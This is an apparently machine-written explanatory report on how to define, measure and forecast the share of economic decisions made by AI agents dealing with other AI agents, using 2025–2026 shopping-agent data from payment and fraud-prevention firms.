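# Forecasting the share of economic decisions made by AI agents transacting with other AI agents

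## AI agents as buyers, sellers and screeners

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps without a person approving each one. Companies and households use agents to look for products, negotiate prices, process refunds and interview job applicants. Sometimes the other side uses an agent too. A shopper's agent may deal with a shop's agent, and an application written by one program may be screened by another, which decides which applicants go forward. A decision is agent-to-agent when a program decides for each side and no person approves the particular deal. Forecasting what share of all economic decisions will be made this way, and by when, starts with what these programs do and where in a deal a person still has a say.

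Definitions of an agent vary, and the easiest way to see the boundary is to compare agents with chatbots and rule-based automation. If an office needs coffee, a chatbot can suggest which beans to buy, but a person then chooses, orders and pays. A fixed reorder rule works without supervision. When stock falls below five kilos, software orders twenty from the usual supplier, even if the price has doubled, because someone made that decision in advance. An agent receives a goal, such as keeping the office in decent coffee for under £150 a month. It checks the stock, detects the price rise, looks up other roasters and orders from one of them. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), makes the same distinctions in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). It describes traditional automation as following predefined rules and chatbots as mainly generating responses,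 while agents make judgements that depend on context, including when to act and when to ask for confirmation.

### From request to payment

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to buy a used folding bicycle this week for at most $80, and the seller is a person with a phone.

The buyer decides what to ask for, but the agent has to fill in what the request leaves out, such as the wheel size and how much rust is acceptable. The agent then chooses which sites to search, which listings to drop and how to rank the rest. A chatbot would stop there and show the buyer the ranking, but the agent writes to the seller and offers $55. The seller considers the offer and asks for $75. The agent may accept or refuse on its own, within the $80 limit, or take the price back to the buyer. Finally, payment requires a card or account that the agent has authority to use, and the buyer may have to confirm again. Several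 companies have published agent payment protocols, which are sets of rules by which an agent can prove that authority.

For a forecast, what matters most is who accepts the offer. If the buyer reads the offer and approves it, a person has made the purchase, even if an agent did the searching and haggling. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), its consumer agent Muse can negotiate and pay but checks with its user before a purchase. Other arrangements are harder to classify. The CMA describes an illustrative case in which an agent switches a household's utility providers and cancels its subscriptions within limits the household set beforehand, raising an alert only before irreversible or high-impact decisions. Approval can also become a habit. The CMA warns that people who delegate for long enough may defer too readily to the program, and a person who approves orders without reading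 them approves them in form only.

In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a market among its staff in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees each received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's standing instructions. Software then gave the agents turns at random in a chat channel, where they could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could intervene, and the agents did not ask their owners to approve deals. In one run of the market, a seller's agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. The run whose deals were carried out produced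 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the owners then met to hand over the goods. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading small items with money they had been given, so the result shows that such deals work from end to end but not how often the public would choose them.

| Point in the purchase | Agent for the buyer only | Agents for both |
|---|---|---|
| What to buy, and the price limit | Buyer | Buyer |
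| What to sell, and the lowest price | Seller | Seller |
| Which listings to consider | Buyer's agent | Buyer's agent |
| Offers and counter-offers | Buyer's agent and the seller | Both agents |
| Acceptance for the buyer | Buyer's agent, or the buyer if it asks | Buyer's agent, or the buyer if it asks |
| Acceptance for the seller | Seller | Seller's agent, or the seller if it asks |
| Payment | Buyer's agent, or the buyer | Buyer's agent, or the buyer |

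An ordinary web shop's software already accepts any order at the posted price once the card clears, and no clerk looks at it. If an AI agent places the order, there may be no person on either side of the sale, though few people would call the shop's checkout an AI agent. Whether such a sale counts depends on the definition, and that choice greatly affects the estimated share. Screening has the same structure. An applicant's agent picks vacancies and writes the applications, an employer's program rejects or advances them, and the open question is again whether a person looks at each case before the answer goes out.

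### Why people would delegate

Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs. They are the costs of using a market beyond the price of the good itself: finding and comparing prices, bargaining, writing contracts, and checking that the other side delivers. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such costs shape how people organise production, because a firm that finds the market too expensive to use will do the work in-house. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Much of the cost of transacting is the cost of human labour, and agents could do the same tasks for almost nothing. According to the paper, people will use agents either to get a better decision than they would have reached alone, or to get a similar or even worse one with far less effort.

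That account comes down to a comparison. Let *h* be what it costs a person, mostly in time, to handle a purchase herself. Let *a* be the cost of using the agent, including any fee and the time she spends checking its work, and let *L* be the loss she expects because the agent chooses worse than she would. Delegation pays when

*h* − *a* > *L*.

If she values an hour at $20 and the agent costs $2, she gains by delegating an hour of comparison as long as she expects to lose less than $18 from its choice. If the agent chooses better than she does, *L* is negative, and delegating can benefit her even if it saves no time.

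Approval belongs in *a*. On a $6 purchase, reading the agent's proposal may take nearly as long as choosing, so approval removes most of the time saved. On a house, an hour's reading is trivial compared with the possible loss. People are therefore likely to give up approval first on small and frequent purchases, which would raise agents' share of the number of decisions well before their share of the money spent. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first in markets where people already hire human agents or rely on large matching platforms, such as property, job search and freelance work. The two expectations are compatible, because an agent can do all the preparatory work on a flat purchase and leave the final decision to the buyer. In that case, heavy use of agents in the property market would be weak evidence of agent-to-agent decisions.

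*The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that adoption will depend on how many things a person cares about at once. A home seller can say in a sentence that they want a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer cares about schools, commute, light, layout and much else, so selling should be easier to hand over to an agent. The chapter also predicts that agents will attempt deals nobody would otherwise have bothered with and run many negotiations in parallel over long periods, such as bargaining in January 2026 over rentals for the summer of 2027. If so, agents' share of decisions could rise even if people kept making all their current purchases themselves, because the agents' deals would add to the total. However, some people like shopping, which works against adoption. The slides for the chapter by Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) cite Kurt Vonnegut's essay on going out to buy envelopes as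 a case where the transaction cost is the pleasure.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give more attention to *L*. They agree that agents which search and check prices with little effort would bring markets closer to the textbook ideal. But nobody can write down everything they want, so an agent always acts on an imperfect copy of its owner's preferences, and small imperfections can lead to large losses. They cite a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of potential partners for their owners. In the model, people do better by meeting just two candidates themselves when enough different traits matter. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by Zhong that applies directly to the approval step. Each member of a chain of decision-makers may correct an error or introduce a new one, and the member with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors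 should decide last. That is probably a person at present. Hadfield and Koh don't think this is inevitable, and if agents overtake people on this ratio, accuracy will no longer be a reason to require a human signature.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents act for every party. In one example, two travellers want the same hotel for the same dates, and their agents bargain with a third agent that handles the booking. One traveller's agent gives way in return for a payment from the other's, which it can spend on requests its owner cares about more. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call a set of linked markets of this kind a "sandbox economy" and ask how permeable it is, meaning how far events inside it can affect the economy outside. They argue that without deliberate design, a large and highly permeable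 sandbox economy will emerge.

None of the three works measures the share of decisions that agents make with other agents. They give reasons to expect that share to rise and reasons it might stall, but no dates or quantities. Shahidi and colleagues also say that the agents they wrote about did not yet exist in the form they imagined.

### What depends on the share

Tomašev and colleagues point out that containing harm within the sandbox depends on the fraction of all economic activity that passes through it. The other risks in these papers also depend on agents' share of economic activity. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' mistakes leave market prices unchanged if each consumer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, which could shift prices if they made half of all purchases, though it would hardly matter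 if they made one in a thousand.

Algorithmic collusion requires sellers, specifically, to use programs. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate, and the CMA warns that agents could make the problem worse. The usual example of the risk to market stability is the 2010 "flash crash", which trading algorithms probably aggravated and which erased about $1 trillion of share value in roughly fifteen minutes.

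Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so Tomašev and colleagues expect that people will often be unable to supervise them as they act. Reviewing the decisions afterwards may not help much either. In some runs of its market, Anthropic secretly gave part of the staff a weaker model. The stronger model earned $2.68 more on average when it sold a given item and paid $2.45 less when it bought, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Other mistakes are easier to spot, such as when one employee's agent bought him a snowboard he already owned.

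### Terms used in forecasting

Unlike the theorists, a forecaster has to commit to numbers, and usually starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their record to serve as an initial estimate. The spread of trading algorithms through stock markets is an obvious candidate. The base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred within the class. For example, if a forecaster found twelve markets in which programs took over one side, and in three of them programs were on both sides of most deals within ten years, the base rate in this hypothetical class would be 3/12, or 25%. She would then adjust that rate for whatever is peculiar to the present case. The base rate depends heavily on the choice of class, however. Including only markets that were already electronic will probably raise it, and including forgotten ventures will lower it.

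A probability interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. For example, "There is an 80% chance that the share will lie between 1% and 15%" (again with invented figures) leaves a 20% chance that the share falls outside that range. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur, and about 80% of her 80% intervals contain the true value. If the share ends up outside her range, she may have been overconfident or just unlucky, and it takes dozens of settled forecasts to tell which. A forecaster who gives the base rate every time can be well calibrated but add nothing about the case at hand. A better forecaster gives narrower intervals that still contain the true value as often as she said they would. This can be checked only if two people who examine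 the same market would arrive at the same share.

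## Defining the share to be forecast

Estimates of today's share could range from near zero to near 100%, depending on what counts as a decision, which programs qualify as AI agents, whether transactions are measured by number or value, what total they are divided by, and how much human approval is allowed. Counting only purchases in which language-model agents decide for both sides without anyone's approval, and dividing their value by all consumer spending, gives a share near zero. Another definition includes every transaction that software concludes on both sides, from share trades to the automated auctions that sell advertising space as a web page loads, and divides by the number of all transactions. Those auctions are so numerous that, under this definition, programs may already make most economic decisions with each other.

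### What one decision is

A purchase that takes forty messages could be counted as one decision or as forty. The simplest rule is to count each concluded deal once and, when agents screen applications, each final answer once. Failed offers are not counted. Otherwise, an agent that asked fifty suppliers for a price and bought from one would add forty-nine refusals to the total, and easy haggling would raise the share without any extra business.

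A repeat order counts as a new decision only if it forms a new contract. The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), separates forming a contract from performing it in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a template for national laws on deals made by software. A fixed monthly coffee subscription is one contract, so its twelve deliveries a year carry out one decision by a person. A program that orders beans whenever stock runs low forms a new contract each time, so each order counts. The rule matters because subscriptions are common, with about 23% of US Amazon shoppers having an active Subscribe & Save order in 2024, according to McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce*. The one exception is for screening, when an insurer rejects a claim. UNCITRAL treats the rejection as part of performing the contract, but it counts here because it decides whether money changes hands.

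UNCITRAL avoids the word "decision" for what software does because it could suggest that a program has a will of its own. In a forecast, "a program decides" need only mean that the program's output settles the deal and no person has to review it.

### Which programs qualify

The narrow count includes only agents built on general AI models. The broad count adds rule-based and specialised programs, such as trading algorithms.

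On the broad count, agent-to-agent deals are decades old. A carmaker's computer orders parts when stock falls below a set level, and the supplier's computer confirms the order if it is within preset limits. US law accepts such contracts. Under Minnesota's statute, *Automated Transactions* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Every state except New York has adopted the uniform act behind this statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's guide, *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

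The legal categories, however, are too wide to serve as a measure. Another state's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines an automated transaction as one in which no individual ordinarily reviews the acts of "one or both parties". Almost all online shopping meets that definition, including buying a book from a web shop, because the shop's side runs by itself. UNCITRAL distinguishes deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, from non-deterministic ones. That distinction is closer to the line between the two counts, but it still misclassifies some programs, since a trading algorithm can behave unpredictably without being built on a general model.

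### Deals or dollars, and out of what

The count share is the agents' share of all decisions by number, and the value share is their share by money. The two can differ widely over the same period. FF News' *Businesses on Stripe Processed More Than $40 Billion* reports that Stripe, a payments company, handled more than 578 million transactions from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2025, averaging about $69 each. If programs had made another 578 million payments of one cent, the number of transactions would have doubled, but their total value would have risen by less than 0.02%.

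The choice of denominator can change the share as much. Suppose agents complete $5 billion of purchases a year in a country with $1 trillion of online retail and $20 trillion of consumer spending (invented figures). Those purchases are 0.5% of online retail but 0.025% of consumer spending. Adding purchases between businesses makes the denominator larger still, though it also brings in the carmaker's automated orders. Counting all transactions adds financial trading, where turnover is far larger than retail sales and programs have long been active.

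Gross domestic product is a poor denominator for payments because it counts only the value that each business adds. If a baker pays a miller $1 for flour and sells the bread for $3, payments total $4, but the two have added only $3 of value (ignoring the miller's own costs). Stripe's customers processed $1.9 trillion in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter*, and dividing that by world GDP would exaggerate Stripe's share of the economy. Indirect indicators don't measure the share of decisions made by agents either. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) tracks AI investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity demand and labour-market projections, all of which could rise while people still approved every purchase.

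### How much approval to allow

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The scale below, for purchases, takes most of its steps and examples from McKinsey's six-level scale, and its last step from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which classifies agents by the role left to the user.

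| Step | What the person does | Example | Does a program decide for the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Chooses and pays | Compare three pairs of headphones | No |
| Assembly | Checks out a basket that the agent filled | Put together a winter outfit under $150 | No |
| Approval of each deal | Confirms before the agent pays | Book this hotel once I say yes | No |
| Authority within rules | Sets conditions in advance | Buy these trainers if they fall below $80 | Yes, unless it refers the deal back |
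| Standing authority with exceptions | Sets a continuing goal and answers when asked | Keep household essentials under $300 a month | Yes, unless it refers the deal back |
| Standing authority without review | Can watch, or switch the agent off | Run all household buying | Yes |

McKinsey's scale reserves its top level for commerce between agents, so it merges two separate questions, how much the buyer delegates and whether the seller is also an agent. In Anthropic's staff market, agents with fairly simple instructions dealt with other agents from the first day. A forecast should therefore use the buyer's level on the scale to determine only the buyer-side share, and assess the seller separately.

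A decision counts as an AI agent's when a person has given the agent authority to act within rules, rather than approving each deal. UNCITRAL defines an automated system as one that can act without "necessary" human review, a word it chose so that oversight alone would not disqualify a system. A program can therefore be making the decisions even if people spot-check it and can switch it off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, so a forecaster who counted only those agents would start from a share of about zero.

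Approvals that people give without reading are hard to classify, because logs can record whether the buyer had to press a button but not whether she thought about it. A more practical rule is to treat every required confirmation as human approval and report very quick ones separately. The confirmation must come from a human, though. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's "user" to be another AI system, but a purchase that one program proposes and another approves has no human approval.

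They also argue that developers choose how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. A very capable agent may still have to ask for approval before every payment. The share could therefore stay the same as models improve, until companies and their customers change the settings.

Stripe's founders ranked shopping agents by how little the buyer has to specify. ATXP's *Stripe's 5 Levels of Agentic Commerce* lists the levels as eliminating web forms, descriptive search, persistence, delegation and anticipation. In early 2026, according to Payments Dive, the founders wrote that the industry was "hovering on the edge of levels 1 and 2". At those levels an agent can find a product and fill in the address, but the buyer still makes the purchase.

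### From two one-sided shares to a joint share

Few sources measure deals with programs on both sides, but many measure one side. Let *b* be the buyer-side share, the fraction of a sector's deals in which a program decides for the buyer, and let *q* be the seller-side share. If buyers and sellers met at random, programs would decide for both sides in *b* × *q* of the deals.

They may not meet at random. Shopping agents may favour shops whose software is easy for them to use, and some shops may block them. The matching ratio *m* corrects for this. It is the observed share with programs on both sides, divided by *b* × *q*, so a ratio above 1 means that programs meet more often than chance predicts. (In some electronic markets, trading records allow researchers to measure how often computers trade with computers.) Finally, each sector has a weight *w*, its fraction of all decisions, and the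 weights add up to 1. The agent-to-agent share of the whole economy is then

*A* = Σ *w* · *b* · *q* · *m*,

where Σ means adding up the sectors. For a count share, all four quantities must refer to numbers of deals, and for a value share, to money.

In a sector where programs decide for 5% of buyers and 40% of sellers, random meeting would put programs on both sides of 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of transactions. If the multiplier *m* is 1.5, this joint share is 3%.

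Even a forecaster who knows nothing about *m* can limit the answer, because the joint share must lie between

max(0, *b* + *q* − 1) and min(*b*, *q*).

The upper bound holds because every agent-to-agent deal needs a program on each side, so the share of such deals can't exceed the share with a program on the less automated side. Here, only 5% of deals have a buyer's program, so at most 5% can have programs on both sides, even if every seller automates. A forecaster who sees sellers adopting agents quickly should therefore check whether buyers are adopting them too before raising her estimate.

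Human buyers take part in 1 − *b* of deals and human sellers in 1 − *q*. If those deals never overlap, they make up 2 − *b* − *q* of the total, and the remaining *b* + *q* − 1 is the lower bound on the share between programs. In the example this is negative, so the lower bound is zero, because every buyer's program might be dealing with a human seller. With *b* at 70% and *q* at 80%, programs must deal with each other in 50% to 70% of cases.

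The bounds also restrict *m*, which can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of *b* and *q*. In the 5% and 40% case the limit is 2.5, so a guess of 3 would be too high. When both shares reach 90%, *m* must lie between about 0.99 and 1.11. Matching is therefore a large source of uncertainty early in adoption, but that uncertainty shrinks as both shares approach 100%.

### When count and value part

An invented economy has two sectors. In the first, programs and people buy snippets of data for $1 each. In the second, firms buy machines for $10,000 each. Every purchase within a sector costs the same, so each sector's joint share is the same whether it is measured by number of purchases or by value.

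| | Data | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| Total spending | $990,000 | $100 million |
| Weight by number | 99% | 1% |
| Weight by value | about 1% | about 99% |
| Buyer-side share *b* | 60% | 5% |
| Seller-side share *q* | 100% | 40% |
| Matching ratio *m* | 1 | 1.5 |
| Agent-to-agent share | 60% | 3% |

The count share is 0.99 × 60% + 0.01 × 3%, or about 59%. The value share is about 3.6%. Both shares were 3% before anyone sold data, so the new market raised the count share by 56 points without changing how any firm bought machines. A headline that programs make "most decisions" would be true of this economy, but it would mislead anyone interested in how the money is spent.

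### Hard cases

When an agent fills in an ordinary web form and pays for a buyer, the order counts toward the buyer-side share. The shop's checkout is a rule-based program, so the sale is agent-to-agent on the broad count but not on the narrow one, which requires an agent built on a general model on each side. Agent-placed orders, which an agent completes itself, including payment, should have their own tally.

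An agent that buys from a data service at a fixed price raises the same issue, since the seller's program only checks the payment. It is also unclear how many decisions to count. Every payment is a decision if the agent pays for each lookup and could go elsewhere each time, but buying a month's access is one decision, even if thousands of lookups follow. A change in billing could therefore multiply the share measured by number of decisions, even if the agent behaves the same way.

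When an airline's pricing algorithm sets a fare and a traveller accepts it, a program decides for the seller and a person decides for the buyer. On the broad count, the sale adds to *q* but not to the joint share.

The last case is two agents of one company, such as a warehouse agent that requests stock from a purchasing agent. A draft chapter of the IMF's manual on international accounts defines a transaction mainly as an interaction between institutional units "by mutual agreement", and two departments are normally parts of one unit. The draft allows statisticians to treat some actions within a unit as transactions when that helps their analysis, but a forecaster should leave these out. Otherwise, a company could raise the share by splitting one task among ten agents. Sales between separately owned companies count even if both use the same model. All the agents in Anthropic's market were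 copies of Claude, but they acted for different people with different money.

### Questions that could be resolved

A forecast question needs to specify these choices and name a source for resolving it. The three questions below are ordered from the easiest to answer to the most informative.

1. What percentage of global online orders in Cyber Week 2027 will Salesforce report that AI and agents influenced? The source is the company's release after the week. For 2025, Salesforce reported 20% of orders and $67 billion of sales, after Salesforce had predicted 22% of sales and $73 billion. The question is easy to settle, but it concerns AI-influenced sales, in which AI played any part, including a product recommendation to a human buyer. It says little about agents dealing with agents, and it should be void if Salesforce changes its method.

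2. Will AI agents complete at least 1% of Stripe's total payment volume in 2028, counting only orders that the buyer did not have to confirm? The source is Stripe's annual letter for that year. This is a buyer-side value share, so the seller may be a person or an ordinary checkout. If the letter doesn't give the agents' part of the volume, the question should be void, since "no" would treat silence as evidence of low use.

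3. Of online purchases by US adults in October 2028, what percentage, by number and by value, will have an agent built on a general AI model deciding for each side, with no person required to approve the deal? The source would be a commissioned random sample of 10,000 purchases, with the buyers' order records matched to the sellers' logs. If the true count share were 1%, the sample would contain about 100 such deals and give a margin of error of roughly 0.2 percentage points. The value share would need a larger sample, because a few expensive purchases could dominate it.

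## Measuring agent purchases in consumer shopping

Online shopping is a good place to start measuring because payment companies, software firms and fraud-prevention services publish figures every year for Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday. During Cyber Week 2026, AI agents placed well under 1% of online orders. Salesforce expected AI to influence about a fifth of the money spent. The two figures are compatible because Salesforce's includes purchases that people made with some help from AI.

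### Visits, influenced sales and orders

If a shopper asks ChatGPT which running shoes to buy and clicks a link in its answer, her arrival at the shop is an AI-referred visit. If she buys the shoes, the purchase is an AI-influenced sale. A purchase is also an AI-influenced sale if the shopper has never used a chatbot but follows a suggestion from the shop's own AI assistant. Neither purchase is an agent-placed order, because a person checks out and pays.

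AI-referred visits to US retail sites on Cyber Monday rose 91% in one year and 1,373% in two, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which counts people who click a link. These figures imply that visits multiplied by about 7.7 (14.73 / 1.91) in the first of the two years, an increase of 671%.

Black Friday had a similar slowdown. In Adobe's data, AI-referred visits grew 805% in 2025, according to Restaurant Business' *On Black Friday, a glimpse at how AI shopping might impact restaurants*, and about 100% in 2026, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese commentary *美国黑五消费* (2026). But only the percentage growth slowed. For every 100 AI-referred visits on Cyber Monday 2024, there were about 771 in 2025 and 1,473 in 2026, so the second year added slightly more visits than the first.

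Salesforce's estimates of the same kind of traffic differ from Adobe's. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) gives Salesforce's growth figure as 123%, while Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) gives 67% for the United States alone. Estimates are likely to differ between companies that track different shops.

Adobe found that visits from AI services on Cyber Monday 2026 were 72% more likely than other visits to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. They also brought in 103% more revenue per visit, which implies that the average purchase was about 18% larger (2.03/1.72). These figures are evidence that people use AI to choose what to buy, but they are of little use for measuring delegation. If agents took over the checkout, AI-referred visits could even fall, because buyers would no longer need to click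 through to the shop.

AI-influenced sales are a far larger and looser category. Before Cyber Week, Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of $357 billion in global online sales, or 21%, according to 金融界's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额3570亿美元* (2026). That would be only 13% more than in 2025, although visits from AI services roughly doubled. Most influenced sales therefore probably come from sources other than chatbot links, such as recommendations on the shops' own sites. Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) reports that Salesforce later found that one in five shoppers had started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. This can't confirm the forecast, because it is a share of shoppers rather than sales.

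### From Instant Checkout to Muse

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. The buyer still made the decision, because they had to confirm the order, address and payment. Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, under which a shop hands its checkout to the agent, so ChatGPT could complete purchases only at shops that supported the protocol.

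A year later, most agent purchases still went through a protocol. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, tracks agent-placed orders across a global network of merchants. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that 85% of those orders went through a protocol in the week of September 7, 2026. Two weeks later, Forter first detected orders from Muse, the personal agent that Meta had just launched. Muse doesn't need a protocol because it opens the shop's ordinary web pages, fills the basket, types in the address and pays. By the week of November 23, 80% of agent orders went through shop pages and 20% through protocols. ChatGPT's protocol purchases made up 18% of all agent orders.

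| Agent | Share of agent orders, Nov 23–29 | Share over 90 days | Average order over 90 days | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | $229 | Shop pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | 15% | $283 | Shop pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | $238 | Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 | Shop pages |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | $235 | Shop pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | $116 | Protocol |

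Muse is free, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs with fees on the purchases Muse makes, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Muse passed 10 million users about six weeks after its launch in the United States and Canada, and about a quarter of them shopped with it, according to 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026).

Muse doesn't always complete a purchase. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, it failed to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone, waited 17 hours and then suggested that the user order them from Amazon himself. If he did, the sale was AI-influenced, even though it began as a task for the agent.

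### How large the share was

Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore, citing the *New York Times*. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025. Measured against that earlier total, the agents' share would be 0.05%. If Stripe's total grew by a quarter in 2026, to $50 billion, the share was 0.04%.

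The share of orders by number was probably lower still. If agent orders on Stripe averaged $218, as agent orders on Forter's network did during the peak season, $20 million would be about 92,000 orders, or roughly one in 6,300 of Stripe's 578 million transactions over the same days in 2025. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives a very similar ratio of one order in 6,150, or 0.016%. The two figures may well share a source, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

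Other companies give only upper limits. Adyen, another payments company, put agents at less than 0.5% of what it processed from Black Friday to Cyber Monday (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Accertify, a fraud prevention company, found that agents had ordered from 55% of the online retailers in its Black Friday sample but had made well under 1% of the purchases. The two figures differ so much because a single agent order is enough to count a retailer toward the 55%, even if the retailer had a million orders. A forecaster who used the 55% as the share of purchases made by agents would overstate that share by a factor of at least 50.

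| Who measured it | What it covers | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Its payments, Black Friday to Cyber Monday, against the 2025 total | About 0.05% by value |
| Unclear (reported by Manic) | Orders around Black Friday | About 0.016% by number |
| Unclear (reported by 凤凰网) | Global online transactions | 0.4% by number, 0.2% by value |
| Adyen | Its payments, Black Friday to Cyber Monday | Under 0.5% |
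| Accertify | A sample of online retailers on Black Friday | Well under 1% of purchases |

News outlets have widely repeated the claim that agents make 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% by value, but it isn't clear who measured this. 凤凰网 takes both figures from a report that The Next Web published on November 27, and gives them right after Adobe data without attributing them to Adobe. The summary of 虎嗅网's article seems to credit Forter, but the article itself names no source. The figures were already published on Black Friday, so they can't cover the whole of Cyber Week.

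The figures of 0.4% of purchases and 0.2% of spending for agents also don't fit Forter's data. They imply that an agent's average order is about half the size of everyone else's, but on Forter's network it was more than twice as large, at $218 against $98 for direct purchases. With orders of those sizes, 0.4% of purchases would be about 0.9% of spending. The two shares must be based on different shops from Forter's averages, or on a different definition of an agent's purchase. They may not come from the same study as each other.

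Differences in coverage could also explain why 0.2% is four times Stripe's share. Stripe's total includes software subscriptions and payments between businesses, which a consumer's shopping agent rarely makes, so the same agent orders are a smaller share of that total than of retail alone. Stripe may also miss some agent purchases. Those that AI assistants make through Link, its digital wallet, are easy to identify, but an agent that types an ordinary card number into a shop's page can look much like a person.

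Muse's own figures allow a rough check. If a quarter of its 10 million users each made one purchase in the first six weeks, at the $200 average that 凤凰网 reports, they spent $500 million, or about $12 million a day. Five days at that rate would total $60 million, or 0.12% of the $48.6 billion that Adobe estimates Americans spent online from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday. Including repeat purchases, the holiday rush and other agents would raise the share. Excluding Canadians' purchases and people who shopped with Muse but bought nothing would lower it.

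A reasonable starting estimate for agent purchases in late 2026 is therefore about 0.1% of online consumer spending, with a plausible range of 0.03% to 0.3%. The share for the whole year must be lower, because the most popular agent didn't exist until September. The share of all consumer spending, including rent, restaurants and physical shops, is lower still.

Shops can't yet supply a better number. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, a survey of 60 US merchants with revenue between $50 million and $1 billion, found that none of those selling through their own site or app could consistently connect AI-driven visits to completed purchases. Of these merchants, 51% could identify some of the visits, 37% knew that a visit came from an AI platform but lost track of it before the purchase, and 12% couldn't tell agents from people at all. Although 82% of the merchants surveyed said that AI-driven product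 discovery had helped their business, this figure reflects impressions more than measurement because they lacked a reliable link to sales.

### Why the growth multiples are so large

During Cyber Week 2026, agents placed 197 times as many orders on Forter's network as in the 2025 peak season. At the end of November, they placed 16 times as many as in the first week of September. Agents' share could still be 0.1%, because it started close to zero. If a network had 100,000 agent orders in 2026, a 197-fold increase would mean it had about 500 the year before.

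Muse's launch accounts for much of the increase since September. Muse placed no orders in the first week of September and 53% of the total in the last week of November. The other agents' 47% was about 7.5 times the September level for all agents (0.47 × 16). Without Muse, their orders would have grown somewhat more, since some Muse users would have tried another agent.

If the mix of checkout methods in the first week of September was the same as in the second, protocol orders rose about fourfold, from 0.85 to 3.2 times the September total, while orders through shop pages rose about 85-fold, from 0.15 to 12.8 times that total. Orders from agents that depended on shops to adopt a protocol grew at a fairly ordinary rate for a new product going into the holidays. Nearly all the remaining growth came from agents that could use any shop that didn't block them.

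But the agents that use ordinary shop pages are also the hardest to detect. Forter can count an agent's orders only once it can recognise that agent, and until then they may be mistaken for a person's. 虎嗅网 lists wider detection among the reasons to distrust the growth multiples, along with the tiny base and the new products. Wider detection raises the recorded total even if agents buy no more than before, and the published figures don't separate this effect from real growth in agent purchases.

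The season affects the 16-fold increase much more than the 197-fold increase. The 16-fold increase compares a quiet week in September with the busiest shopping days of the year, when people also buy more. The 197-fold increase compares two peak seasons, so the seasonal effect largely cancels out. The total value that Forter approved, from agents and people together, rose 19% over the same year. If the number of orders rose at a similar rate, agents' share of orders grew about 165-fold.

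Growth in agent traffic is weaker evidence of agent purchases than growth in agent orders. An agent that compares twenty shops makes twenty visits and places at most one order, so traffic can rise steeply while purchases hardly change. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a cybersecurity company, recorded a 100-fold surge in agent traffic before the holidays. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that traffic from shopping agents quadrupled in a month on commercetools, a platform that runs online shops. Commercetools handled 42.7 million orders during the period but did not disclose what share of its traffic came from agents.

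### Large orders came first

Agents on Forter's network started with larger purchases than we would expect if delegation saves the most effort, relative to the risk, on small and frequent ones such as paper towels. 26% of agent orders were under $50, 46% were between $50 and $200, and 28% were above $200. The average order was $509 for travel, $249 for physical goods, $132 for digital goods and $119 for food delivery.

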